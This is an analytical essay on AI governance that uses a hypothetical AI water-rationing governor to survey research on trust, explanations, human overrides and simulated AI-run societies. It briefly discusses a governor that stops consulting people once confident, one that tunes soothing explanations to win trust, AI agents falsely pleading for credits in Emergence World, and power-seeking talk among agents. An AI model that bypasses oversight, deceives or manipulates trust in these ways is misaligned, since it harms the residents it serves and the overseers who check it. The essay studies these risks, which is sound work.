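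An unconditional veto for the household would make things worse, because the family with the pool would use it too and the average would be 0. If the household can block the order only with a doctor's letter, the governor still cuts off the family with the pool but spares the one with the patient, and the average rises to 1.9. This override more than doubles the value of the decision even if the family knows nothing about the aquifer, because the family knows who lives in the house and can prove it.

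As the governor becomes surer, it has less reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information about people's wishes might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Hourly meter readings give the governor such a source. If it becomes 99.9% sure that the household has a pool, waiting for a possible doctor's letter adds only 0.02 to the average, which may be less than the cost of sending a notice. A governor that maximised the average would then stop asking, and one such household in a thousand would lose the water it needed for dialysis. The town can prevent this by giving patients a legal right to water that they can claim without waiting for the governor to ask.

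## How people's trust and overrides respond to what they are told

A legal right to water protects a dialysis patient only if someone in the house is prepared to invoke it against a governor that is usually right. That depends partly on trust, meaning their willingness to rely on the governor. Trustworthiness is whether the governor deserves that reliance. Researchers can measure trust with a short questionnaire, but measuring trustworthiness requires a record of decisions and a way to tell good ones from bad. Most experiments therefore measure only trust, and in many of them researchers ask participants about a hypothetical system.

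Suppose the governor issues 100 rationing orders and residents, who can't tell right orders from wrong ones, accept 60% of them. The governor then starts adding a paragraph of reasons to each order. If the reasons only increase trust, residents might accept 80% of the orders, right and wrong alike. If the reasons help residents tell the orders apart, they might accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows the number of right orders they accept plus the number of wrong ones they block.

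| | Governor right 80 times in 100 | Governor right 30 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56 | 46 |
| Reasons that only raise trust | 68 | 38 |
| Reasons that help residents tell orders apart | 76 | 66 |

More trust helps residents when the governor is good and hurts them when it is bad. Even with the good governor, more trust lets 16 wrong orders through instead of 12. A finding that explanations raise trust is therefore welcome only if there is separate evidence that the system deserves that trust.

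### Who people want to decide

Starke and Lünich (2020) showed 572 members of a German online panel the same pie chart of the European Union's budget. Some read that politicians set the budget, some that an AI system did, and some that politicians passed a budget proposed by an AI. On a five-point scale, participants rated citizens' say in the process at only 1.9 when politicians decided alone. The rating was about 0.26 lower when politicians passed an AI's proposal and about 0.5 lower when the AI decided alone. Participants also thought the process less fair and were less willing to accept the decision when the AI decided alone, with both ratings about 0.35 lower than for politicians. On those two measures, politicians passing an AI's proposal scored about the same as politicians deciding alone.

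Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, studied a more concrete decision, where to put wind turbines, with a sample of 1,205 Germans matched to the population on age, gender and education. The sites were proposed either by an AI, using data that included local acceptance, or by a citizens' council. A regional authority made the final decision in both versions. Participants rated citizens' say 0.23 lower with the AI, but did not detectably differ in how fair they found the process, how well they expected it to work or whether they accepted the decision. Few planning decisions in Germany involve a citizens' council, so the AI might compare better with ordinary practice. Some participants also read a quotation from the economics minister presenting energy as a security matter, which made no detectable difference.

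Other studies find that people prefer to keep a human involved. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compared four arrangements, from full human discretion to full automation, in settings that included predictive policing. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. In Finland, *Algorithmic governance* (2025) ran survey experiments about child protection with 842 top public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, but more among the administrators than among the citizens. Officials who judge by their own reactions may therefore expect transparency to reassure the public more than it does.

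General assurances seem to have even less effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI barely changed citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Existing attitudes, such as privacy concerns and trust in government, predicted their answers better.

Participants in the budget experiment knew only that politicians would pass the AI's proposal, not whether the politicians understood it or how often they would change it. Human approval improved the ratings anyway, so a town could gain perceived legitimacy by having a council sign the governor's orders, even if the council never read them.

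### Explanations and outcomes

Explanations may matter most to people who are disappointed. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course who marked each other's work and received final grades calculated by an algorithm. Some students saw only their grade, some also read a short explanation of the calculation, and some saw the grade, the explanation and the raw marks. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they had read the short explanation. Adding the raw marks reduced that benefit.

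Many researchers concluded from this that a moderate amount of explanation is best. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested the idea with 929 people in Germany. Each participant saw four scenarios in which an AI appeared to hand out work tasks, working hours, garden plots or kindergarten places. One group got no explanation, another got a short list of the factors the AI considered, and the third got a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. Participants received what they had asked for in half of the scenarios.

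Esch and colleagues found that the amount of explanation had no overall effect on fairness ratings, trust or acceptance. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect, favoured no effect by about 300 to 1 or more. The data also counted against Kizilcec's pattern, in which explanations help mainly people who are disappointed.

The two experiments may still be compatible, because Kizilcec's students had real grades at stake, while nobody in the German study lost a kindergarten place. But his sample was small, with an average of about 17 students per group when divided by level of explanation and by whether the student was disappointed. His result therefore needs a larger replication with real stakes.

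Whether participants got what they wanted had the strongest effect on every measure Esch and colleagues used. It even changed their ratings of the procedure, although they had the same information about it whether they won or lost. In the town, a governor that always rationed the same 40 households and spared the other 60 might score well on procedural fairness in a survey, because most respondents would have kept their water.

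The people most exposed to a system may trust it least. A study of AI in welfare decisions by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* adds that other people overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when they could earn money by guessing accurately. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. A council of people who rarely lose their water could likewise overestimate how much people who often lose it trust the system.

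*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) found a way to make decisions more acceptable to people who disagree with them. It used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy issues, and displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom encountered decisions they disagreed with, those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. They learned mostly about their fellow citizens rather than about an algorithm. A household that loses its garden might accept rationing more readily after hearing from the family with the dialysis machine. But a governor that chose which stories people heard could make a harsh order look humane.

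It is less clear how trust changes with the stakes. Lünich and colleagues cite one study in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-impact areas such as health and justice, and others in which people preferred human advisers when risks were high. The type of task may also matter. Participants in the study by Esch and colleagues trusted the AI more with tasks they considered mechanical than with tasks they considered human. Residents may therefore trust an AI governor to read a gauge but not to choose which family goes without water.

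### Access, reasons and empty reasons

A town could publish its AI governor's code, or it could tell each household why it lost its water. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared access to an algorithm with an explanation of its decision. The scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of that trust extended to the human official, but the effects weren't consistent across scenarios.

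Fang and colleagues repeated *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in 2025. According to FORRT's public record of replications, they confirmed that explanation raises trust but found that access matters too. Access could be valuable even if it didn't affect trust. Most residents will never read the governor's code, but a hydrologist who does might find an error.

The format of an explanation often makes little difference. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested a tool that searches for good settings by trial and error, and found that explanations in rules, pictures and ordinary language all raised trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2025) found that any form of explanation increased people's trust in a police algorithm's advice and their trusting behaviour towards it. The second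 of its two experiments, which had 1,005 participants according to an earlier abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), added advice about what people could do instead. This advice had a limited but real effect. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

People sometimes comply with an empty explanation as readily as with a real one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person said only that they had to make copies. When it was for 20 pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% with the real one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al.,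 2019) tested the idea on software that recommends meals. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but with only 30 participants in three groups, the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate difference.

There is some evidence that empty explanations raise trust when little is at stake, and the photocopier result suggests that people look harder at reasons when the stakes are higher. A governor could still build trust by giving empty reasons for hundreds of small orders, then rely on that trust when issuing a large one. Nobody in these experiments dealt with a system for long enough to show whether this would work.

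A better test is to show people a good system and a bad one and see whether explanations help them tell the two apart. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) came close to this by having people decide on loans with two AI systems, one better than the other. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with explanations that users could explore. But novices responded mostly to whether there was an explanation, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, cite an experiment in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. Both results are reasons to have a specialist check a governor's explanations before anyone treats residents' trust in them as a good sign.

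### Admitting that AI was involved

Some disclosures lower trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that the AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, didn't prevent the loss. Trust fell even further when someone else revealed that the person had used AI.

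In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann offer an explanation. People who learn that someone used AI see that person's way of working as less typical, then the person as less committed to the job, and then the work as less authentic. Most of this concerns what people expect of other people. It may not apply to a governor that everyone knows is an AI, because residents already expect AI to do the work. It applies more naturally to a council member who asks a chatbot how to vote on rationing.

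Given these findings, that council member has an incentive to keep quiet about using AI. If admitting it lowers trust in her by 18 points and exposure would lower it by 30, hiding it protects her reputation better on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 60%. The 30 is only an assumption, but any penalty for honesty creates the same incentive when exposure is unlikely enough. An official who discloses her AI use is then trusted less than one who successfully hides it, even though she is more trustworthy. A town that wants to know when its officials use AI shouldn't rely on them to volunteer it.

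*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail readers got about the use of AI in news writing, and found that not every disclosure reduced their trust. Reimann told Ober that the loss of trust may fade as people get used to the technology.

### What makes people override

People can lose faith in an algorithm faster than its errors justify. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

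The same researchers found a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), where participants predicted students' test scores. About a third chose to use the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, a 2-point limit worked almost as well. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also earned more, mainly because they were more likely to use the model.

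A small power to override can thus improve decisions by keeping people from abandoning a good system, even if their adjustments add no information. But it would also make them more likely to stay with a bad system. A governor that let each household adjust its ration by 2% might face much less opposition to the rations it set, whether or not they were good.

Many policies rely on officials to catch a machine's mistakes, but officials might defer to it too readily (automation bias) or follow its advice mainly when it fits their stereotypes (selective adherence). *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for both. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants,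 had the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public in training and experience, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The absence of automation bias is only partly reassuring, because people can also defer too much to human experts.

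Selten and colleagues tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. This makes officers a reasonable safeguard against absurd advice, but it also means that a good system will seldom correct an officer who is wrong, because its advice will conflict with the officer's judgement.

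### Which overrides added information

Laboratory studies can show what prompts people to override an algorithm, but judging whether they were right to do so requires records of real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, it compares judges who were assigned similar cases more or less at random but released different shares of defendants.

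In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to highly salient events.

In a more encouraging case, child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool's recommendation when the score it showed was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The workers used the tool to screen calls about possible abuse, and a technical fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. They also knew what the caller had said, which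 the tool didn't take into account.

Suppose an AI governor is right in 90% of its orders to cut off a household, and wrongly blocking an order is as bad as wrongly letting one through. Blocking an order then helps only if the order is more likely wrong than right, so the evidence against it must be more than nine times as likely to appear when the order is wrong as when it is right. A feeling that the governor has been harsh lately won't meet that standard, but a doctor's letter will. If the governor is right 99% of the time, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. As a governor becomes more accurate, people have less reason to override it on a general impression, but specific facts it doesn't have are still a good reason.

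The standard is lower when a wrong order does more harm than a right one does good. In the earlier example, cutting off a household with a pool was worth 2 to the town, and cutting off one with a dialysis patient was worth −20. Blocking the order is worthwhile if the chance of a patient is above 1 in 11. Most overrides made at that threshold would block a correct order to cut off a household with a pool, and a study that only counted correct predictions would mark them as failures.

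People also sometimes override an algorithm because they have a different aim from the one it was built for. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges were more lenient towards young defendants than the scores suggested, although young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency made their decisions less accurate as predictions of crime, but it makes sense if the judges thought that young people are less to blame, which a risk score doesn't measure. Whether judges should have this discretion is a question about values that accuracy statistics can't settle.

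The overrides that clearly added information came from people who knew a relevant fact that the system lacked. A vivid recent event, a stereotype, or the sight of a few errors by a model that was still better than the alternative led to bad overrides. A town could encourage the useful kind by asking anyone who overrides the governor to say what they know that it doesn't. The town should keep a separate route for objections to the governor's values, since a resident who thinks gardens matter more than the governor assumes has no missing fact to report.

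### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a flawed system onto the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

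The survey experiments make this objection more worrying. People rate decisions as more legitimate when a human is involved, but nine in ten of the bail judges made things worse when they intervened. People's approval of human involvement therefore isn't evidence that it works, although these findings come from different settings and don't show that any one public has been fooled.

One reply is that oversight fails for reasons institutions can change. The hotline workers noticed bad scores because they had other information in front of them, and a minority of judges beat the algorithm. An agency could give its overseers a separate source of information, track how their overrides turn out, and leave the decisions to those who do well. This is compatible with Green's own proposal that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both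 to democratic review before they adopt the system.

Another reply is that overrides have purposes besides catching errors. Pettit objects to power that citizens can't contest, and his objection doesn't depend on how often their overrides are right. This is a good reason to keep the power to stop a governor, but a much weaker reason to have a tired official approve each order, because that official's signature gives residents no control. Green's objection succeeds against that sort of oversight, and a town that relied on it would only appear to supervise its governor.

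### From one ruling to ten years of rulings

Most of these experiments asked people about one or a few decisions by a system that was new to them. Residents of the town would live under the same governor for years, so several of the findings might be different for them.

Algorithm aversion could be worse with an AI governor. If seeing a model make ordinary forecasting errors puts people off, then seeing a governor give prudent orders that look needless seven times in ten, as they do when the water level is 14, could turn people against it entirely. Publishing the water level and the refill rule would help because residents could check the orders, even if transparency did not increase trust in general.

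Losses could also accumulate. Esch and colleagues gave every participant a good result half the time, while the east side of town might lose its water every summer. Since a single bad outcome lowered trust so strongly, repeated ones might lead a district to reject everything the governor does. They might equally lead people to stop paying attention, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

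Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at overriding an algorithm. Most bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm despite having decided many cases. One likely reason is that they never find out what the people they detained would have done if released. Residents who lift a rationing order can see whether the wells fail, so they have a better chance of learning.

These findings may also not apply in other cultures. Much of the evidence comes from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026), a review of surveys across countries, concludes that perceptions of legitimacy vary by culture and by what people know.

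The largest difference from the experiments may be that a governor can learn from its citizens' reactions. In an experiment, the researchers write the explanations in advance, and every participant in a group reads the same one. A governor that issued thousands of orders could try different wordings and keep whichever drew the fewest objections. If people respond more to the presence of a reason than to its content, this process would favour soothing explanations over informative ones, even if nobody intended it. Rising trust would then show only that the governor had become better at gaining trust. To find out whether the governor deserved that trust, the town would have to compare its orders with what happened to the water.

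## Simulated societies with an AI in charge

A governor's orders are hard to judge in a real town because nobody sees what would have happened under the opposite order. In a simulation, researchers can test both. Several teams have built small societies in which AIs make rules for other AIs or for paid volunteers, mostly to find better rules rather than to study legitimacy.

### A tax planner that could not see skill

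In the AI Economist, the simulated economy where an AI planner taxes AI workers, four workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. The planner sets new tax rates at the start of each of ten periods, and the workers share the revenue equally.

The planner sees the market, the whole map and what everyone owns, but not how skilled the workers are or how hard they work. Each worker sees its own skill, the nearby map, the market and the current tax rates. Workers can't vote or refuse to pay taxes, but they can work less.

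Zheng and colleagues trained the planner to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. By that measure, it did 16% better than a leading formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than with no taxes. In their 2021 version, they reported a 12% gain over the Saez formula in a four-worker world.

The AI workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. For example, if the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays only 70. The planner still outperformed the other tax systems.

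Zheng and colleagues then tested the taxes on people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order. Participants earned $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10. The researchers used one fixed schedule from the earlier simulations, so the AI didn't adjust taxes during play. They divided the schedule's income brackets by three because people earned less than the AI workers had.

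In one batch of 51 games, the AI's tax schedule did about as well as the Saez and US federal schedules on productivity times equality, and significantly better than no taxes. In another batch of 60 games, it beat all three on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The human players also did things the AI workers hadn't, such as blocking others' access to resources or trapping them in corners. A governor that tested its rules only on simulated citizens could miss such behaviour.

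Participants could see the full tax schedule, the rate they were currently paying and how many more houses it would be profitable to build. Zheng and colleagues don't mention telling them that an AI had designed one of the schedules, and participants couldn't vote on the taxes or opt out. The results are therefore evidence about the AI's schedule, not about whether participants would accept an AI's authority to set it.

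*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) extended the AI Economist to give the workers a vote on how to spend tax revenue, though the planner always set the tax rates. Six AI workers ranked three materials, and the tax money went towards producing more of them. In one version, each worker decided how to spend its own taxes. In another, the planner combined everyone's rankings, and in a third, the planner made the choice itself.

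Productivity, equality and the position of the worst-off worker were all best when the planner decided everything. This seems to be only weak support for an informed ruler, because Dizaji ran just two simulations of each system and calls the work exploratory. Equality was higher when the planner counted a random half of the votes than when it counted them all, which suggests that chance strongly affected the results.

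### Voting between rules that nobody explained

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on an AI's rule for dividing a shared fund. In each round of their game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into the fund, which grew by 60%. A referee then divided the fund among them. One player got 10 coins a round, and the other three got between 2 and 10 each.

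The team, based mostly at DeepMind, first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds.

| Rival | How it divided the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
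| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A second AI | By a rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their earnings | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | By their own judgement, for £2 per vote won | 63.3% |

The winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the coins were distributed most unequally, it got 47.4% of the votes and the liberal egalitarian rule got the rest, but the difference was not reliable.

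Voters saw what every player contributed and received, but they knew the referees only as "A" and "B" and had to work out the rules from experience. They judged a governor by its record, as Raz's account would allow. They could reject the AI's rule in favour of the rival but couldn't reject both. If three of the four voted for A, the group had a 75% chance of playing under A, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

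This secrecy wasn't necessary, because the AI's rule has no memory and a single chart can show how it turns contributions into payouts. The team could have shown the chart to half the voters to see whether it changed their votes.

An AI that tries to win votes may do so at a minority's expense. When coins were unequally distributed, the second AI paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority. It still lost the vote, because the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The richest player had this leverage because the others needed those coins, whereas a household with a dialysis patient has no such leverage over its neighbours.

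Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest building in protections for minorities. They also reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies, with elected officials deciding whether to implement them.

### A simpler rule that people preferred

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to the aquifer. A manager gave four players flowers from a field that held at most 200. The players kept some as earnings and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. If the field emptied, it couldn't recover. Players could see the size of the field and what everyone received and returned. They couldn't vote on the manager, but they could choose to return no flowers.

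When the manager shared the flowers equally, players tended to stop returning them, and only 5% of games reached the 40th round with all four players still active. When it shared them in proportion to what players had last returned, 60% of games reached the 40th round, but none with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return. With an AI manager, 65% of games reached the 40th round, more than half of them with all four players still active, and total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. The AI briefly cut off players who returned nothing, then tempted them back with a generous offer.

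The AI's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. If R is the number of flowers in the field, the manager shares a fraction (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. With 200 flowers it shares everything equally, with 190 about a third, with 180 about a tenth, and with 150 almost nothing. The researchers told players, without giving the formula, that the manager gives to everyone when flowers are plentiful and favours those who returned the most when flowers are scarce.

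In one experiment, players earned about as much under a simpler rule as under the AI, with less inequality. A retrained AI later produced higher earnings but more inequality. Players still rated the simpler rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

People may have preferred the simpler rule because they understood it. Players under that rule had read how it worked, while players under the AI had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. But the rules and the inequality they produced also differed, so any of these differences could explain the preference. Having another group play under the simpler rule after reading only about its goal would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the rule.

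People can also adapt to a rule that nobody explains. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row with the retrained AI and earned more in the third than in the first. So a town's growing cooperation with its governor is weak evidence that residents understand it.

### Emergence World had no governor

Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described five simulations, "each governed by a different AI". But *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the May 2026 account by the developer, Emergence AI, describes agents that governed themselves, with no separate governor. Each world had ten AI agents. In four of the worlds, all ten ran on the same model, and the fifth had a mixture.

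Any agent at the town hall could propose a rule, which passed if 70% of the votes were in favour. A vote could amend the constitution, redistribute resources or delete an agent. Agents knew what they had seen, remembered or looked up. The closest thing to a governor was the software that ran the world, which recorded everything and blocked any action whose conditions an agent hadn't met. Agents could vote against a proposal, but they couldn't challenge the software.

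All ten agents in the world that ran on Anthropic's Claude survived the full 15 days and committed no crimes. The Gemini agents also survived but committed 683 crimes. The Grok agents committed 183 and all died in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and died within a week. Three agents survived in the mixed world. These figures come from one run of each world, though Emergence AI found the same broad pattern when it repeated the runs.

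The Claude agents considered 58 proposals with an approval rate of 98%. *Emergence World*, the accompanying paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), makes clear that this is the share of individual votes in favour, not the share of proposals that passed. The agents cast 332 votes, so about 325 were in favour and 7 against. That is an average of 5.7 votes per proposal in a world of ten agents, so about four agents typically didn't vote. They may have been opposed, indifferent or somewhere else, since voting required a visit to the town hall.

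The agents had the power to refuse but hardly used it. Blocking a proposal with six voters takes two votes against, so seven votes against could have blocked at most three such proposals. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". Akkil and colleagues also put it in their rubber-stamp category, but think so much voting suggests active engagement.

Approval can be high for a good reason, such as agents discussing their ideas first and proposing only the popular ones. But these voters were also ten copies of one model with different roles. If the model has a blind spot, all ten copies probably share it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people. Approval in the mixed world was near 55%, which fits the idea that copies of one model agree more readily, although that world also had more conflict to disagree about.

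Consent also depends on what voters know. The Claude world had no crimes but more verified deception than any other. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have run out, when the researchers' ledger showed that it still had some. An agent that voted for an aid fund because of such pleas would have approved it on false information.

The researchers could test whether approval reflects consent by adding proposals that voters ought to reject, such as one that gives all the credits to a single agent. If these also get 98% approval, the votes are weak evidence of consent. A town could use the same test on a council that approves its governor's orders.

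### Adding a charter and a mediator

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) separated the rulers from the ruled, although all of them were AIs. Its 17 agents included ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister and a mediator, and they had traumatic pasts and hidden agendas. Elections were the citizens' main means of refusal. Over ten sessions, the agents faced a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage, with rumours that a council member was diverting water to political allies.

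The experiment compared a minimal charter with one that required officials to put public welfare first, include minorities and state the trade-offs in their decisions. A third version added an AI mediator that looked for compromises.

| | Minimal charter, free debate | Stronger charter, free debate | Stronger charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
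| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The power-seeking score comes from a program that scans what agents say and write for statements such as a call to ban the opposition from a debate. The officials' instructions included the stronger charter, so it isn't surprising that they talked less about holding on to power. An official could learn to avoid such language while still pursuing a hidden agenda. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the score can miss subtle manipulation and that they ran each version only a few times. They report results for the mediator only in combination with the stronger charter, so the mediator may not help where the rules are weak.

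### A governor that people are meant to break

Societies made up entirely of AIs can't show what people would accept, and the games with human players lasted about half an hour. A possible next step is a small AI governor with a continuing task, serving a few people who run their community as a minimal democracy. Its builders would deliberately leave it flawed and invite the members to break it.

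People who try to break a chatbot usually want it to produce forbidden content, but the members would try to get the governor to favour one member over another, ignore someone's rights, or meet its objective to the letter while defeating its purpose. After each failure, the builders would repair whatever had allowed it, such as the identity checks, the voting procedure or the constitution, and the members would try again.

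For example, ten gardeners might let an AI schedule the water from a shared tank. One might register twice to get a second vote, and another might tell the AI every day that his tomatoes are dying. If either trick works, the gardeners lose some vegetables and the AI's builders learn about a weakness that could be disastrous in a town.

Success would be harder to interpret, because the gardeners know one another and can look inside the tank. Nobody will spend months trying to corrupt the garden's watering schedule, as someone might to control a town's water. A governor that survives every attack the gardeners think of may still fail against a better-funded attack.

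### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how much citizens could see of the governor's internals while keeping the governor the same. The 2025 flower study came closest, but it changed the rule along with the explanation.

The aquifer would suit such an experiment. Groups of four people could play the residents for money. Each round would reset the aquifer's level to 14 or 17 with equal probability, and the chance of a dry year would be 0.3 as before. Rationing would cost the group 3, and a failure of the wells would cost 20. Rationing is therefore worthwhile at 14, where going without it would cost 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average, but not at 17, where the wells are safe.

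Some groups would have a careful governor that rations only at 14, and others a governor that always rations to save on pumping. No group would know at the start which kind it had. The researchers would give each group one of five kinds of information:

- only whether rationing is in force
- the water level as well
- the level and the refill rule
- the level, the refill rule and the governor's objective
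- an equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the history of the town's pumps

The irrelevant text would show whether people respond to the information or just to being told something. Half of the groups could lift any rationing order by majority vote, while the others could only say whether they would have lifted it.

The average loss per round depends on how residents use their vote:

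| What residents do | Careful governor | Pump-saving governor |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every order | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lift every order | 3 | 3 |
| Lift only orders made at 17 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Residents with a careful governor can't do better than accepting every order, so disclosure has no practical benefit for them. Residents with the pump-saving governor can halve their losses if they know the level and the rule. If disclosure increased acceptance of both governors equally, it would raise perceived legitimacy without helping residents tell good orders from bad.

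Partial disclosure could even do harm, because residents who see the level but are wrong about the refill rule may lift prudent orders. Under the careful governor, that mistake would double their losses from 1.5 to 3.

The researchers should record how often groups lift right and wrong orders, judging each order by the level at the time, not by the weather that followed. They should also record the groups' losses, whether residents understood the information, and how strongly they thought the governor had a right to decide, before and after they saw the results. Every condition could use the same sequence of levels and weather, so no group would be unluckier than another. The experiment should run for enough rounds to see whether a few bad results cause algorithm aversion, and whether it fades.

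Five kinds of information, two governors and two voting arrangements make 20 combinations. With 40 groups of four in each, the experiment would need 3,200 people, fewer than the 4,952 in the flower study.

Comparing groups with and without a vote would show whether the power to override makes a governor seem more legitimate even to groups that never use it. Residents who know the level and the refill rule already have all they need to choose correctly, so the condition that reveals the objective can't reduce their losses any further. If they then rate the pump-saving governor lower, it will be because they object to its motives.

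## Disclosure: what governments have had to reveal about their models

Governments that rule with the help of models have usually decided for themselves how much residents learn about those models, whereas researchers running an experiment can set this exactly for each group. Some governments have disclosed a model only after a court, a parliament or many critics pressed them to.

### A calculator that anyone could run

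In 2015 the Netherlands adopted a programme to reduce the nitrogen that settles on protected nature areas while still allowing some growth in farming, roads and housing. Anyone whose project might add nitrogen had to calculate the amount with AERIUS, a government software package. Authorities used the result to decide whether the project needed a permit and whether the programme had room for the added nitrogen. An environmental group challenged permits for several farms near protected peat bogs.

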